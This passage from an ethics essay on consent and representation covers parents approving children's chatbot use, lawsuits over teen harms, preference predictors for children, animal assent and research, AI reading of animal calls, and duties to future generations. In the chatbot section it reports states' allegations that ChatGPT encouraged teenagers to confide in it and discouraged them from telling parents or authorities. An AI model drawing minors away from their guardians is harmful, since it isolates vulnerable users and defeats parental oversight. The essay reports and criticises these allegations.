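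Peter cannot predict what the chatbot will say to Ella, but that alone does not make his permission worthless, since he cannot predict what her teacher will say either. But the school vetted the teacher, other adults see her work, and Ella will probably complain to him if the teacher is cruel. Peter can sensibly agree without knowing the details because these checks will catch most serious problems. A chatbot, however, talks to Ella alone, possibly at midnight, and its maker can change how it behaves without her noticing.

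Peter's click is therefore best understood as permission for ordinary use of the product the company described to him. It covers the mistakes any parent would expect, such as a wrong date for the Battle of Hastings, but not a chatbot that flirts with Ella or helps her starve herself. Peter could not have consented to that even if the notice had mentioned it, because parents have no authority to agree to serious harm to their child.

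American courts have faced a similar question about waivers. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), a 12-year-old boy was injured at a skate park after his mother signed a form giving up his right to sue. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the waiver against him, but held him to her agreement that an arbitrator rather than a jury would hear the claim. Some other states enforce such waivers. New Jersey's approach suits chatbots better because the company, unlike the parent, can test and change the product.

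### The lawsuits over chatbots

The most obvious worry is companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. But teenagers also confide in general-purpose chatbots, and the largest recent cases concern ChatGPT.

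On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing that information with parents, friends or the authorities. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests the product. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

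If these allegations are true, they undermine parents' permission. A parent whom the company misled about testing did not make an informed decision. A parent also can withdraw permission only if he finds out that something is wrong, which is less likely if the chatbot has talked his child out of telling him.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company concedes that no system can be perfect, points to parental controls and break reminders, and calls for industry-wide policies. It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's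 use of technology, found that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they do.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot should then avoid romantic language and not encourage emotional dependence. Parents who link their account to their child's can also set quiet hours and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. The automatic protections matter more than the parental controls because they also cover teenagers whose parents have never heard of the controls.

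Legislators can require protections for children whether or not a parent has consented. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. Like limits on risk in research on children, such rules mean that a child's protection doesn't depend entirely on a parent's permission.

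### Whether teenagers should need permission

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl, Juliana, who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. This sequence does not establish that the chatbots caused her death. COPPA requires parental consent only for children under 13, so it would not have required any company to ask her parents.

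Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and some involve parental consent. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would require a parent's verified consent before anyone aged 13 to 17 could open a chatbot account. Children under 13 would need a family account, which parents could also choose for a teenager. The family account would give parents a full record of the child's conversations and tools for analysing them. The bill exempts purely educational chatbots and does not require companies to verify anyone's age. A Senate committee approved it unanimously, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House had already passed a different package.

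In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects to a single federal mandate for how teenagers get access to AI. Another problem is that the bill treats a 17-year-old much like a 13-year-old. Every US state lets at least some minors get treatment for a sexually transmitted infection without a parent's consent, partly because some would otherwise avoid the clinic. Under this bill, a teenager could see a doctor in confidence, but a parent could still read the questions she had asked a chatbot about the infection.

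Alerting parents only when a teenager seems to be in danger would respect her growing competence better than giving them a transcript of everything she types. Doctors already do roughly this with competent teenagers, keeping their confidence unless there is a serious risk. But the company's software has to detect the danger, and parents will not learn of the cases it misses. Independent testing of the alerts would help parents more than a full transcript.

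### Hannah's refusal and a predictor for children

Hannah Jones, an English girl, developed leukaemia at four, and the chemotherapy damaged her heart. By the time she was 12, her doctors thought she would probably die within months without a heart transplant, which carried its own risks. She refused it and wanted to go home with palliative care. She understood what would happen and said she would not change her mind. Several people who spoke to her thought her mature enough to decide, and nobody forced her to have the operation. She later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

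Wilkinson and colleagues use her case to introduce a paediatric preference predictor, which would estimate what a child will want or approve of when she is older. Nobody has built one. It would draw on the child's own writing, online activity and past choices, and on data about how other people's views changed as they grew up. Unlike an unconscious adult, a teenager could also answer its questions directly.

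Predictors for adults are meant to support substituted judgment, in which doctors do what the patient would choose. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that even a correct forecast that Hannah would later be glad of a new heart could not be used this way. An adult who loses capacity once had the authority to decide what should happen to her later, which is why her earlier wishes bind other people. Hannah at 18 did not exist when Hannah was 12, and she could not have had authority over a decision made before she existed. She would exist only if Hannah had the transplant, so doctors would be overruling the 12-year-old on the authority of an adult whom their own decision might bring into existence.

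It is also unclear at what age Hannah's future opinion should count. She might think one thing at 18 and another at 40, and data cannot show which opinion matters more. Most of the available evidence comes from adults reporting whether they are glad that somebody made a decision for them as children, but substituted judgment depends on what they would have chosen at the time.

Even a fairly accurate predictor of a child's future wishes would be hard to justify on the grounds its supporters use for adults. Software that predicts an adult's wishes correctly 80% of the time has an obvious advantage if her relatives do worse. Decisions about children do not depend on guessing their future wishes, so there is no human accuracy rate to compare with the software's. Nobody knows whether an 80% accurate forecast of Hannah's later views would be better than her parents' and doctors' judgment of her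 best interests. Researchers would also need 14 years to find out whether they had correctly predicted a four-year-old's views at 18.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore think that predictions should inform judgments about a child's best interests. A treatment that a child will probably resent for decades is worse for her than one she will come to accept. Predictions would be most useful for older children who do not yet have capacity but will gain it. They would be of little use for infants, whose values could still develop in many directions, and should have no formal role for children who will never have capacity.

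### When the decision shapes the later preference

A decision made in childhood can change what the child later wants. Consider parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound and works best when surgeons fit it early. A girl who grows up with one may value spoken conversation and be glad of it. If she grew up signing among deaf friends instead, she might be just as glad that her parents had left her alone. Wilkinson and colleagues call preferences like these self-reinforcing. Preferences can also be self-negating, when people regret whichever option they got. These invented figures show why the difference matters:

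| Pattern | Glad of the implant, among those who got one | Glad to have no implant, among those who did not | What the predictions favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90% | 10% | The implant |
| Self-reinforcing | 90% | 90% | Neither |
| Self-negating | 20% | 20% | Neither |

If developers trained a predictor only on adults who had received implants, it would forecast 90% approval in both of the first two rows. The parents would take that as strong support for surgery, but in the second row it would give none. They need a forecast for each option, based on people who lived with it. Even then, the groups may have differed from the start. Some researchers claim that puberty blockers make teenagers more likely to take cross-sex hormones later. Doctors may instead have given blockers to the teenagers whose gender identity was already most settled. Wilkinson and colleagues do not choose between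 these explanations, and training a predictor on these records would not show which is right.

Feinberg pointed out in 1980 that a grown child's approval cannot by itself justify the upbringing that produced it. The same is true of a child's use of a companion chatbot. If a girl confides in one for five years and says at 18 that she is glad she did, she may say so because it was good for her, or only because she became attached to it.

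One of the two forecasts in Hannah's case could never be checked, because if she had died at 13, nobody could have asked her whether she regretted refusing. The evidence about life-saving treatment therefore comes only from survivors. Many of them are glad to be alive, including some whom doctors treated against their will. If that were enough to justify forcing treatment on Hannah, it would also justify forcing it on a capable adult, and most people think adults have a right to make even fatal mistakes.

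Hannah also changed her mind before the operation, while she was still free to refuse it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that this freedom may have allowed her to reconsider, and that forcing her might have made her more opposed. An accurate forecast that she would change her mind could therefore have become false if her doctors had used it to overrule her. They could instead have shown her the forecast, told her that people in her position often change their minds, and made sure that she could go home without losing the chance of a transplant.

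## What animals can tell us and who may decide for them

Whoever decides for a cat has to go by how it behaves now, because it will never be able to tell them later, as a grown child might, that they chose badly. Behaviour can reveal a good deal about what an animal wants, but it is harder to say what people may do on that basis.

### Why an eager dog has not consented

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks dogs can consent. On his view, a dog that responds eagerly when its owner mentions a walk agrees to go, and it withdraws its consent if it sits down on the hot pavement and refuses to move. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, disagree because they think the dog lacks the intention that consent requires. To consent is to waive a right on purpose, so anyone who consents must know that she has the right, know that she can waive it, and mean to give someone permission. Few animals,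 if any, have the concept of a right or of permission, so they cannot form this intention. Other philosophers have said that animals lack the information consent requires, but Pepper and Healey reply that a dog choosing between a walk in the sun and a rest in the shade understands everything relevant.

The dog's wanting to go is not enough for consent, because people sometimes want things they have not permitted. Pepper and Healey imagine a patient who fears for her life and wants an operation, but refuses it for religious reasons and even hopes that somebody will overrule her. The surgeon still may not operate, so consent cannot be only a matter of desire.

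What animals understand is an empirical question. When a chimpanzee lets one companion take its food and drives another away, this looks a little like giving permission. But sharing food is very different from authorizing a stranger to draw blood.

Pepper and Healey think that an animal sometimes has a right to decide for itself, if it has a strong enough interest in the matter and is competent to make that decision. In one example, Dan invites a stray cat called Hubert indoors during a Canadian winter. Hubert knows the house and knows he can leave, but on some days he prefers to sit in the snow. Dan may not force him inside, even though a car might hit him. But when a deadly virus spreads among the local cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated while he struggles, because a cat cannot understand what a vaccine is for. Hubert's struggling is then one consideration among several.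 If another cat were terrified of the vet and needed surgery only for a minor complaint, its fear could be a good enough reason not to operate.

Pepper and Healey argue that a competent animal's assent can have the same effect as consent, making an action permissible that would otherwise violate the animal's rights. The UK Supreme Court gave something like assent a similar effect for confined adults in 2026. Pepper and Healey require that the animal understand what is on offer and have a real opportunity to refuse, and that nobody obtain its assent by threatening violence or deprivation. They do not seem to keep to this last condition themselves. They count a dog as assenting when it puts up with a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen, which sounds very like a threat of deprivation.

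### What a preference test can show

Scientists find out what animals prefer by offering them options and recording which they choose. In the 1960s a British government committee, acting as a surrogate for hens, advised farmers not to keep them on fine hexagonal wire because it thought the wire would be uncomfortable. It recommended a heavier mesh instead. The researchers Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose in a study published in 1973, and the hens preferred the fine wire.

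But the test could not show that the hens were content to live on wire, because every floor they were offered was wire. A choice shows only which option an animal prefers, and the animal may find both miserable. By Pepper and Healey's conditions, a hen that chooses one wire floor over another has not validly assented to being kept in the cage, because she had no opportunity to refuse both.

Researchers can learn more by making an animal work for what it gets. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues reported that farmed mink would push heavily weighted doors to reach a pool of water. When the researchers shut them out of the pool for a day, the mink produced more of a stress hormone, much as they did when deprived of food. This is good evidence that a cage without a pool frustrates mink, which researchers could not have learned by comparing two cages that both lacked pools.

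Past experience affects choices too. In the 1970s the biologist Marian Dawkins gave hens a choice between a cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, probably because they were used to it, but came to prefer the run once they had tried it. Animals also choose without knowing what will happen later. Janssens (2024) points out in *What Would Miffy Do?* that a chimpanzee might happily play a game for treats, unaware that the researchers plan to kill it afterwards and study its brain.

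### Heeding dissent in research

Some philosophers would base research rules on dissent because objecting takes little understanding. Johnson describes how a researcher can override an animal's dissent, train the animal so that it never objects, or change the research.

Overriding an animal's objection can spoil the science as well as hurt the animal. A frightened rodent has higher levels of stress hormones and reacts less to pain, so the results may be misleading. Training chimpanzees and macaques to hold out an arm for a needle makes the procedure less frightening for them. But Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, observes that the training may itself be coercive. Training can also remove the objection while leaving the harm in place, because a trained macaque will offer its arm whatever is in the syringe.

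Johnson prefers to change the research. If rats struggle when researchers push a feeding tube down their throats, the researchers could put the drug in an edible gel instead. They could also excuse animals that object. If researchers can predict that the animals will inevitably object, as in tests of poisons, they could decide not to begin. Johnson accepts that this would rule out a great deal of current work. Johnson also suggests finding homes for excused animals, because if the laboratory kills them as no longer useful, objecting has led to their deaths.

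A few institutions have adopted weaker rules. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended limiting behavioural and comparative genetic studies of chimpanzees to "acquiescent animals". Farm Sanctuary in New York allows research only if the animals take part voluntarily and researchers watch their body language. Neither rule covers the mice and rats that make up most laboratory animals.

Dissent is also a poor guide to what is good for an animal. Many pets resist treatment that would cure them, so in veterinary care somebody has to be able to overrule the animal for its own sake. Most experiments do not benefit the animal, so there is much less excuse for ignoring its objection.

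### Asking what the rabbit would do

Janssens, who has served on several Dutch animal research committees, thinks an animal's assent and dissent are too unreliable for complicated decisions. She proposes that a well-informed human consent on the animal's behalf, seek its assent where possible and watch for dissent. The ideal proxy would know the individual animal, know the species and have no stake in the outcome. Since few people meet all these requirements, several could share the role. They would ask what this animal would do if it fully understood the request, rather than whether the experiment's benefits outweigh its harms.

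Janssens applies this to the case of a hundred rabbits needed to develop a vaccine against a deadly rabbit disease. The proxy would want to know how common the disease is, whether the vaccine would help wild rabbits or make intensive rabbit farms more profitable, and whether the researchers would kill the rabbits at the end. Janssens thinks a rabbit might agree to a short, low-risk study followed by a long and peaceful life, but doubts that it would agree to painful procedures and an early death, which rules out most current laboratory experiments on animals.

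This is substituted judgment for a creature that never had capacity, and it has the same problem as the case of Joseph Saikewicz, the man with a severe intellectual disability whose leukaemia went untreated. A rabbit that understood vaccine trials would be so unlike any real rabbit that there is no fact about what it would choose. Janssens concedes that nobody can say of a rabbit, as one might of a grandmother, that she was stubborn and would never have wanted this. Assuming that the rabbit would volunteer to help others is even riskier. Richard McCormick made a similar assumption about children, but he applied it only to studies with no discernible risk. Animal research has no limit on risk like the one that protects children, so a proxy who assumed the rabbit was very generous could approve almost any experiment.

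Human proxies sometimes go against what they think the represented party wants. Janssens cites a study of elderly patients in which almost a third of the proxies who believed the patient would refuse to take part in research still enrolled the patient.

The proposal would work better if the proxy for laboratory animals could only refuse consent. Someone who knew the rabbits and had no stake in the results could block an experiment because it would frighten or kill them, without claiming to know what an imaginary rabbit would have wanted.

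### Owners, committees and court advocates

At present, an animal's owner makes most decisions about it. Suppose Joan had a cat when she moved into the care home, and Peter now looks after it. English law treats the cat as Joan's property. If it needs an expensive operation, the power of attorney requires Peter to decide what is best for Joan, who would presumably want her cat looked after. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires whoever is responsible for an animal to meet its basic needs, but an owner may still have a healthy cat put down, and no guardian has a similar power over a person.

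Owners may love their animals and still decide badly for them. Janssens notes that some prolong treatment because they cannot bear to let go, while others refuse it because of the cost. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) reports that more than half of the world's people live in a household with a pet, so owners' decisions affect very many animals.

An owner's consent may also not reflect what the animal wants. *The Ethics of Privacy and Consent in Anthrozoological Investigations* (Szydlowski, Hooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of roaming cats whose owners gave informed consent on their behalf. The ethics committee insisted on protecting the humans' identities but left the cats out of its review. The researcher noticed only after starting to watch the cats that some did not seem to consent to being stalked, and took care not to disturb them.

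In laboratories, a committee weighs the expected harm to animals against the expected benefit of the research. Mertz, Hetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics*, argue that this comparison favours approval, because EU law allows planned and nearly certain harm to be weighed against benefits that "may ultimately" arrive. Several studies have found committees biased towards approving projects, perhaps because many members work in animal research and are reluctant to criticise colleagues. The committees also focus on experiments, while EU laboratories bred and killed more than 9.5 million animals in 2022 without using them in one.

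Courts have occasionally gone further by hearing from an advocate in animal cases. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in cruelty cases. He once represented a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land, and lost the case. Since 2016, Connecticut judges have been able to appoint an advocate in cases about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog, though the advocate formally represents "the interests of justice" and not the animal. Both arrangements help mainly after someone has been accused of mistreating an animal, and they do nothing for animals whose treatment is legal.

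### Legal persons and political representatives

Some campaigners want courts to recognise animals as legal persons, who can hold rights of their own. Sebo's *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* describes two attempts in New York. In 2018 the state's highest court declined to hear a case about two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, although one judge wrote in support of their claims. In 2022 it ruled against Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, with two judges dissenting. Sebo argues that without personhood, people can usually secure representation for animals only for human purposes, such as protecting property. He would extend at least minimal legal protection to insects and some future AI systems. Some American legislatures, however, have ruled out personhood for both animals and AI.

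Personhood would have got Happy into court, but it would not have determined who should speak for her. The campaigners wanted to move her to a sanctuary, while the zoo maintained that she was well where she was. *Towards An Agency Turn in Animal Law* (Kurki and Siemieniec, 2025) distinguishes between the law considering an animal's best interests, seeking its input, and giving its decision legal effect. All three can apply to one individual. Kurki and Siemieniec imagine a 15-year-old boy whose parents choose his school, whom a judge consults about which parent he will live with, and whom nobody may vaccinate without his consent. A judge deciding which of two divorcing owners keeps a dog could likewise treat its habit of following one of them around the house as evidence, without being bound by it.

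Other proposals would give animals political representatives. In one version, parties would agree on a neutral committee of scientific experts, who would vote on animals' behalf on the few subjects that clearly concern them. *When Animals Enter the Demos* (Paaske and Martin, 2026) identifies two problems with such schemes. First, animals' interests conflict with one another's as well as with ours. Wind turbines, for example, kill birds now but may spare many more animals from climate change later, and it is not obvious which group a representative should side with. Second, there are trillions of wild animals, so they would outvote us on everything if political influence depended on numbers. If it didn't, supporters of these schemes would need to explain why animals should count only a little.

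Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, raise a more basic objection. Supporters of animal voting say that animals' interests are simple and obvious, such as not being killed and having enough to eat. If so, deliberation adds nothing, because everyone already knows what the representatives should conclude. It could also do harm by opening those interests to negotiation. Portuguese bullfighters already claim to be the true representatives of the bull, which they say enjoys the fight. Representatives chosen by politicians would bring society's prejudices with them and would probably do little for rats. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan would rather write animals' basic rights into the constitution than leave them to a vote, just as we would not let a vote decide a human minority's right to life.

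They are right that nobody should bargain over an animal's most basic protections. But voters or legislators usually have to adopt a constitutional right before it can protect anyone. In 2022, about three-quarters of voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a constitutional right to life and to physical and mental integrity for non-human primates. Germany has protected animals in its constitution since 2002 and still has factory farms. Someone has to bring cases under such a clause and argue about what it requires, which is a representative's job. Rights also leave many questions open, including the one about wind turbines. The objection is therefore much stronger against letting representatives trade away animals' basic protections than against letting them demand more. A representative who could propose protections and delay harmful laws, but never agree to remove a protection,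 would avoid most of the danger.

### Machines that already decide for animals

On many dairy farms a robot milks the cows. A cow walks in by herself, usually because there is food inside, and the software reads her tag and either milks her or opens the gate and sends her away. The farmer chose the rules, but nobody approves each decision, much as with the sensor under Joan's mattress. In some barns the cow has assented by coming in, but where one-way gates keep her from the main feed until she has passed the robot, her visit shows little more than that she was hungry.

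Virtual fences raise the same problem more sharply. A collar tracks the cow's position, plays a warning sound as she nears an invisible boundary, and gives her an electric shock if she keeps going. Most cows soon learn to turn back at the sound. To somebody looking only at a map of the cows' positions, the herd would seem happy to stay where it is.

These systems can help animals. Microphones in a pig barn can pick up the coughing that signals an infection before a worker would notice it. But farms have most reason to buy alarms for problems that cost them money, such as lameness, which reduces a cow's milk. They have less reason to detect boredom, which may cost them nothing. Parker and Coghlan, in *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, warn that automation could reduce human oversight and intensify production for billions of animals. They want permanent institutions to represent animals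 in the governance of AI.

### What software can detect in animal sounds

Researchers have also trained software to interpret animals' calls. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues published a study of 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded in situations from birth to slaughter. Their neural network distinguished positive from negative calls with 92% accuracy. In 2025 Briefer's group reported 89% accuracy for a single model covering seven hoofed species, including cows, goats and pigs.

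These figures measure how often the software agreed with labels that people supplied. In the pig study, the researchers classed suckling as positive and castration as negative, which nobody would dispute. Their judgment is less certain when a pig meets an unfamiliar object, and the software can only reproduce that judgment. A preference test is a useful check because it lets the pig show whether it would return to the same situation.

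Researchers have also looked for meaning beyond emotion in animal calls. In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues reported that African elephants seem to address one another with something like names. Their model correctly identified the elephant being addressed in 27.5% of calls, compared with 8% when they fed it scrambled data. Elephants also reacted more strongly to recordings of calls originally addressed to them than to calls addressed to others. However, the team could not pick out the name within the call.

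AI systems that put animal signals into human words are interpreting them, not translating them. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals*, which summarises a 2025 paper, gives the example of an algorithm that turns a whale's song into "I'm lonely". Those words fit the song into a human template and could be wrong about what the whale was expressing. Chatbots that speak as an animal make this problem worse because they can produce fluent sentences that aren't based on any animal's behaviour.

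### Whether a better reading could become consent

Even if the software could always tell whether a pig was afraid and what it wanted, the pig would not have consented to anything, by Pepper and Healey's argument. The software would have removed a barrier to communication, but the pig would still lack the intention to waive a right. Knowing that an animal is calm is not evidence that it has such an intention. Software could change this conclusion only by revealing that some species does have such intentions, such as by showing that whales ask for and grant permission among themselves.

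Better readings of an animal's mood could make its assent easier to judge. A dog that stands still while a stranger brushes it may be relaxed or frozen with fear, and only the relaxed dog is assenting. Software that could tell the difference would help a groomer know when to carry on. Relying on assent works here because the dog understands brushing, but it would not work for surgery, or for an experiment whose purpose the dog cannot grasp, however accurately the software measured its mood.

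For these more serious decisions, AI systems would mainly make dissent harder to ignore. Under the Animal Welfare Act, a person who causes an animal unnecessary suffering commits an offence if he knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that he was likely to do so. A farmer with 2,000 pigs can plausibly say that he did not notice one of them was in pain. He could hardly say so if his own system had flagged the pig's calls for six hours. Once such systems are cheap, a court might ask a farmer without one why he hadn't installed it.

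A reading of distress should therefore be a reason to stop and check on the animal, but no one should treat a reading of contentment as permission. Even software that is 92% accurate misreads some calls, and an animal that has given up objecting may make no sound at all. The system's owner also controls how sensitive it is. A farm could reduce alarms by making its pigs more comfortable or by raising the alarm threshold, and its records might look the same either way. An independent vet or inspector should be able to review the original recordings and visit the pigs.

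## Consent and representation for people not yet born

People alive now can make decisions that kill a woman who will be born in 2600, but nobody can check on her the way an inspector who doubts a farm's records can look at the pigs.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a decision in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community has to choose between a safe energy policy and one Parfit called the Risky Policy. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next century, but it involves burying nuclear waste that will stay radioactive for thousands of years. Earthquakes do not threaten the burial sites for the first few centuries. The community chooses the Risky Policy, and long afterwards an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

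Those people never agreed to the risk, which suggests a simple argument:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk requires their consent.
2. People who do not exist yet cannot consent.
3. The Risky Policy is therefore wrong, unless something other than consent justifies it.

Taken strictly, the first premise rules out too much. It would forbid building a bridge meant to last 150 years, because there is a small chance that it will collapse under people not yet born, and it would forbid ordinary traffic. But people who live with traffic also use the roads, and they can vote and sue. The people whom the waste kills will have had no vote and will have nobody left to sue, and the cheap electricity will have gone to others. The community therefore owes them a better justification than it owes its own members.

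### Whether future people would have agreed

Perhaps future people would have agreed to the policy if somebody could have asked them. The philosopher John Rawls made this kind of hypothetical consent famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or wealth, or which generation they belonged to. Such people would probably accept the bridge but reject the Risky Policy, because they might turn out to live in the century with the earthquake.

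But nobody has ever made this agreement. Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because she is about to win. Before the game she would certainly have agreed to abandon a hand in this situation, but she never did, so she has not broken any promise. The real argument against her is that abandoning the hand is obviously fair, and that argument doesn't depend on the imaginary agreement. Dworkin also described a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. No court should force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

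Dworkin allowed that hypothetical consent matters when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, it already accords with his will when the doctor gives it, so he loses nothing by not being asked. This reasoning doesn't extend to someone who will be born in 2600, because that person has no will today.

David Enoch defends hypothetical consent against a sharper version of the objection. Suppose a doctor may treat an unconscious patient because she would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to see her children grow up. That wish alone then seems to justify the treatment, and her imaginary consent adds nothing. This cannot be quite right, because patients who actually consent also have reasons, and those reasons do not make their consent unnecessary.

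Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent depends on separating two things that people value about consent, sovereignty and nonalienation. Sovereignty is roughly having the final say over one's own life, and nonalienation is roughly living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent cannot provide sovereignty, because the patient never had a say, but it can serve nonalienation. For example, if a doctor withholds blood from an unconscious woman who is a devout Jehovah's Witness, her treatment fits her convictions even though she did not choose it.

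Nobody can know the deepest commitments of someone born in 2600. Assuming that she will want whatever a reasonable person would want repeats McCormick's appeal to what a child ought to want. Enoch mentions a more modest use for hypothetical questions. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do can treat the answer as evidence of what is right, without thinking that it makes the action right. A government can likewise ask whether future people would accept a policy. Their hypothetical acceptance would not give the government permission, but if they clearly would not accept the policy, it is probably unfair to them.

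### Preventing harm and conferring benefits

In 1999 the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that people may sometimes harm someone without his consent to save him from a greater harm, but not merely to give him a benefit. This justification does not rely on imaginary agreement. On her view, a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of danger, but not to give him an extraordinary memory, even if he would be better off overall.

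Shiffrin illustrated this with a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island. He cannot reach them to ask, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may well admit that he is better off with the gold and a broken arm than with neither. Shiffrin thinks he still has a legitimate complaint and that the rich man owes him at least an apology.

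The Risky Policy does badly on this test. Any extra wealth it leaves to later generations is only a benefit, like the gold, and the people who inherit it may not be the ones whom the radiation kills. The case would be different if the community needed nuclear power to prevent a famine that would otherwise last for centuries.

Proposals to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space are harder to judge. They could harm future people, for instance by changing rainfall, but could also protect them from dangerous heat. *Why future generations need a seat at the table*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, complains that the debate concentrates on the risks of using the technology and neglects the cost of not studying it. By Shiffrin's standard, preventing severe heat is the right sort of reason to risk harming future people. However, the people who would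 use the technology belong to the generations that caused much of the warming. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's arm pushing him clear of the driver's own runaway car has a weaker excuse than a passing stranger would, especially if the driver could have braked. Starting the cooling may also take away later generations' chance to refuse it, because temperatures would rise quickly if anyone stopped it while greenhouse gas levels were still high.

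It is not always clear whether a policy prevents harm or confers a benefit. Economic growth might rescue people in 2150 from poverty, or it might add to the comfort of people who would have been comfortable anyway. The answer depends on how they would have lived without that growth, and for people in the distant future there may be no fact about that.

### Parfit's non-identity problem

Suppose Nia is born near one of the burial sites six centuries from now. The radiation gives her an incurable disease that has no symptoms until it kills her at 40, and she has a good life up to then. Parfit showed that she would be mistaken if she complained that the community made her worse off by choosing the Risky Policy.

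If Nia's parents had conceived a child a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different person, as distinct from Nia as a sister would be. A national energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these differences multiply with every generation. Parfit asked his readers how many of them would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Choosing the safe energy policy over the other would have led to an entirely different population six centuries later. Nia would never have existed under the safe policy, so it could not have given her a longer life.

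This is the non-identity problem. If a policy can wrong someone only by making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the community has wronged nobody, even though thousands of people died.

Hypothetical consent looks even less useful here. Nia is glad to be alive and could not have existed without the Risky Policy, so she would presumably have agreed to it. Almost anyone with a life worth living would agree to whatever policy led to their birth. A government could use such consent to justify great recklessness, as long as the consequences were far enough in the future.

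The problem does not affect every decision about the future. Parfit also imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. Leaving the glass probably did not affect who was born, so the child is worse off than she would have been without it. She has rights when she steps on the glass, even though she had none when it was left. In *Enfranchising the future* (2019), a review of ways to represent future people, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey respond similarly to the objection that nobody can owe duties to people who do not exist. They argue that future people will have rights, and that those rights can limit what others do now.

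Parfit thought the Risky Policy was wrong even though it made nobody worse off. He argued that when the same number of people will live whichever policy a community chooses, the outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. On this account, the community acted badly but did not wrong Nia in particular, so she has no complaint of her own.

Others reply that people can wrong someone without making her worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Nia could similarly say that she had a right not to die from other people's waste, whatever else they did for her.

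Parfit doubted that rights could solve the whole problem, because people like Nia might waive them. If a man proposes marriage and the woman accepts, she does not violate his right to privacy by moving in, since he is glad that she does. But the man had invited her, and Nia gave no such invitation. Being glad that something happened does not amount to waiving a claim about it, as the case of the man with the gold and the broken arm shows. The community could also have respected everyone's rights by choosing the safe policy, since Nia would then never have existed and would have had no rights to violate.

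The appeal to rights therefore works well against policies that will poison or kill people. It is much weaker against a policy that leaves people in 2300 comfortable but less rich than a different population would have been. Anyone who objects to that policy has to rely on Parfit's claim that it leads to a worse outcome, because she cannot say that she is defending a particular victim.

### How trust law decides for the unborn

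Lawyers have long had to make decisions for people not yet born, because families leave money to future descendants. Suppose a man puts £2 million in a trust that pays the income to his daughter for life and then divides the capital among whichever of her children outlive her. The daughter is 35 and has one adult son, but she could have more children. Everyone entitled to the fund could agree to change the trust if they were all adults with capacity, but a child who may be born next year cannot agree.

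In 1954 the House of Lords held that English judges had no general power to agree to changes to trusts on behalf of children and unborn people. Parliament responded with the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, which applies in England and Wales. Section 1 allows a court to approve an arrangement for several groups who cannot agree for themselves, including "any person unborn". With one exception, which is not specific to the unborn, the arrangement must benefit the person for whom the court approves it. Living adults must still agree for themselves.

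Judges have disagreed about how much risk they may accept for someone not yet born. In 1965 one judge refused to approve a plan to share out a family's fund on a fixed date instead of after a death. A child born after that date but before the death would have lost any share and received nothing in return. Three years later another judge approved a plan that could also have left an unlucky child worse off, because he thought the chance was small enough that a sensible adult would have taken the risk.

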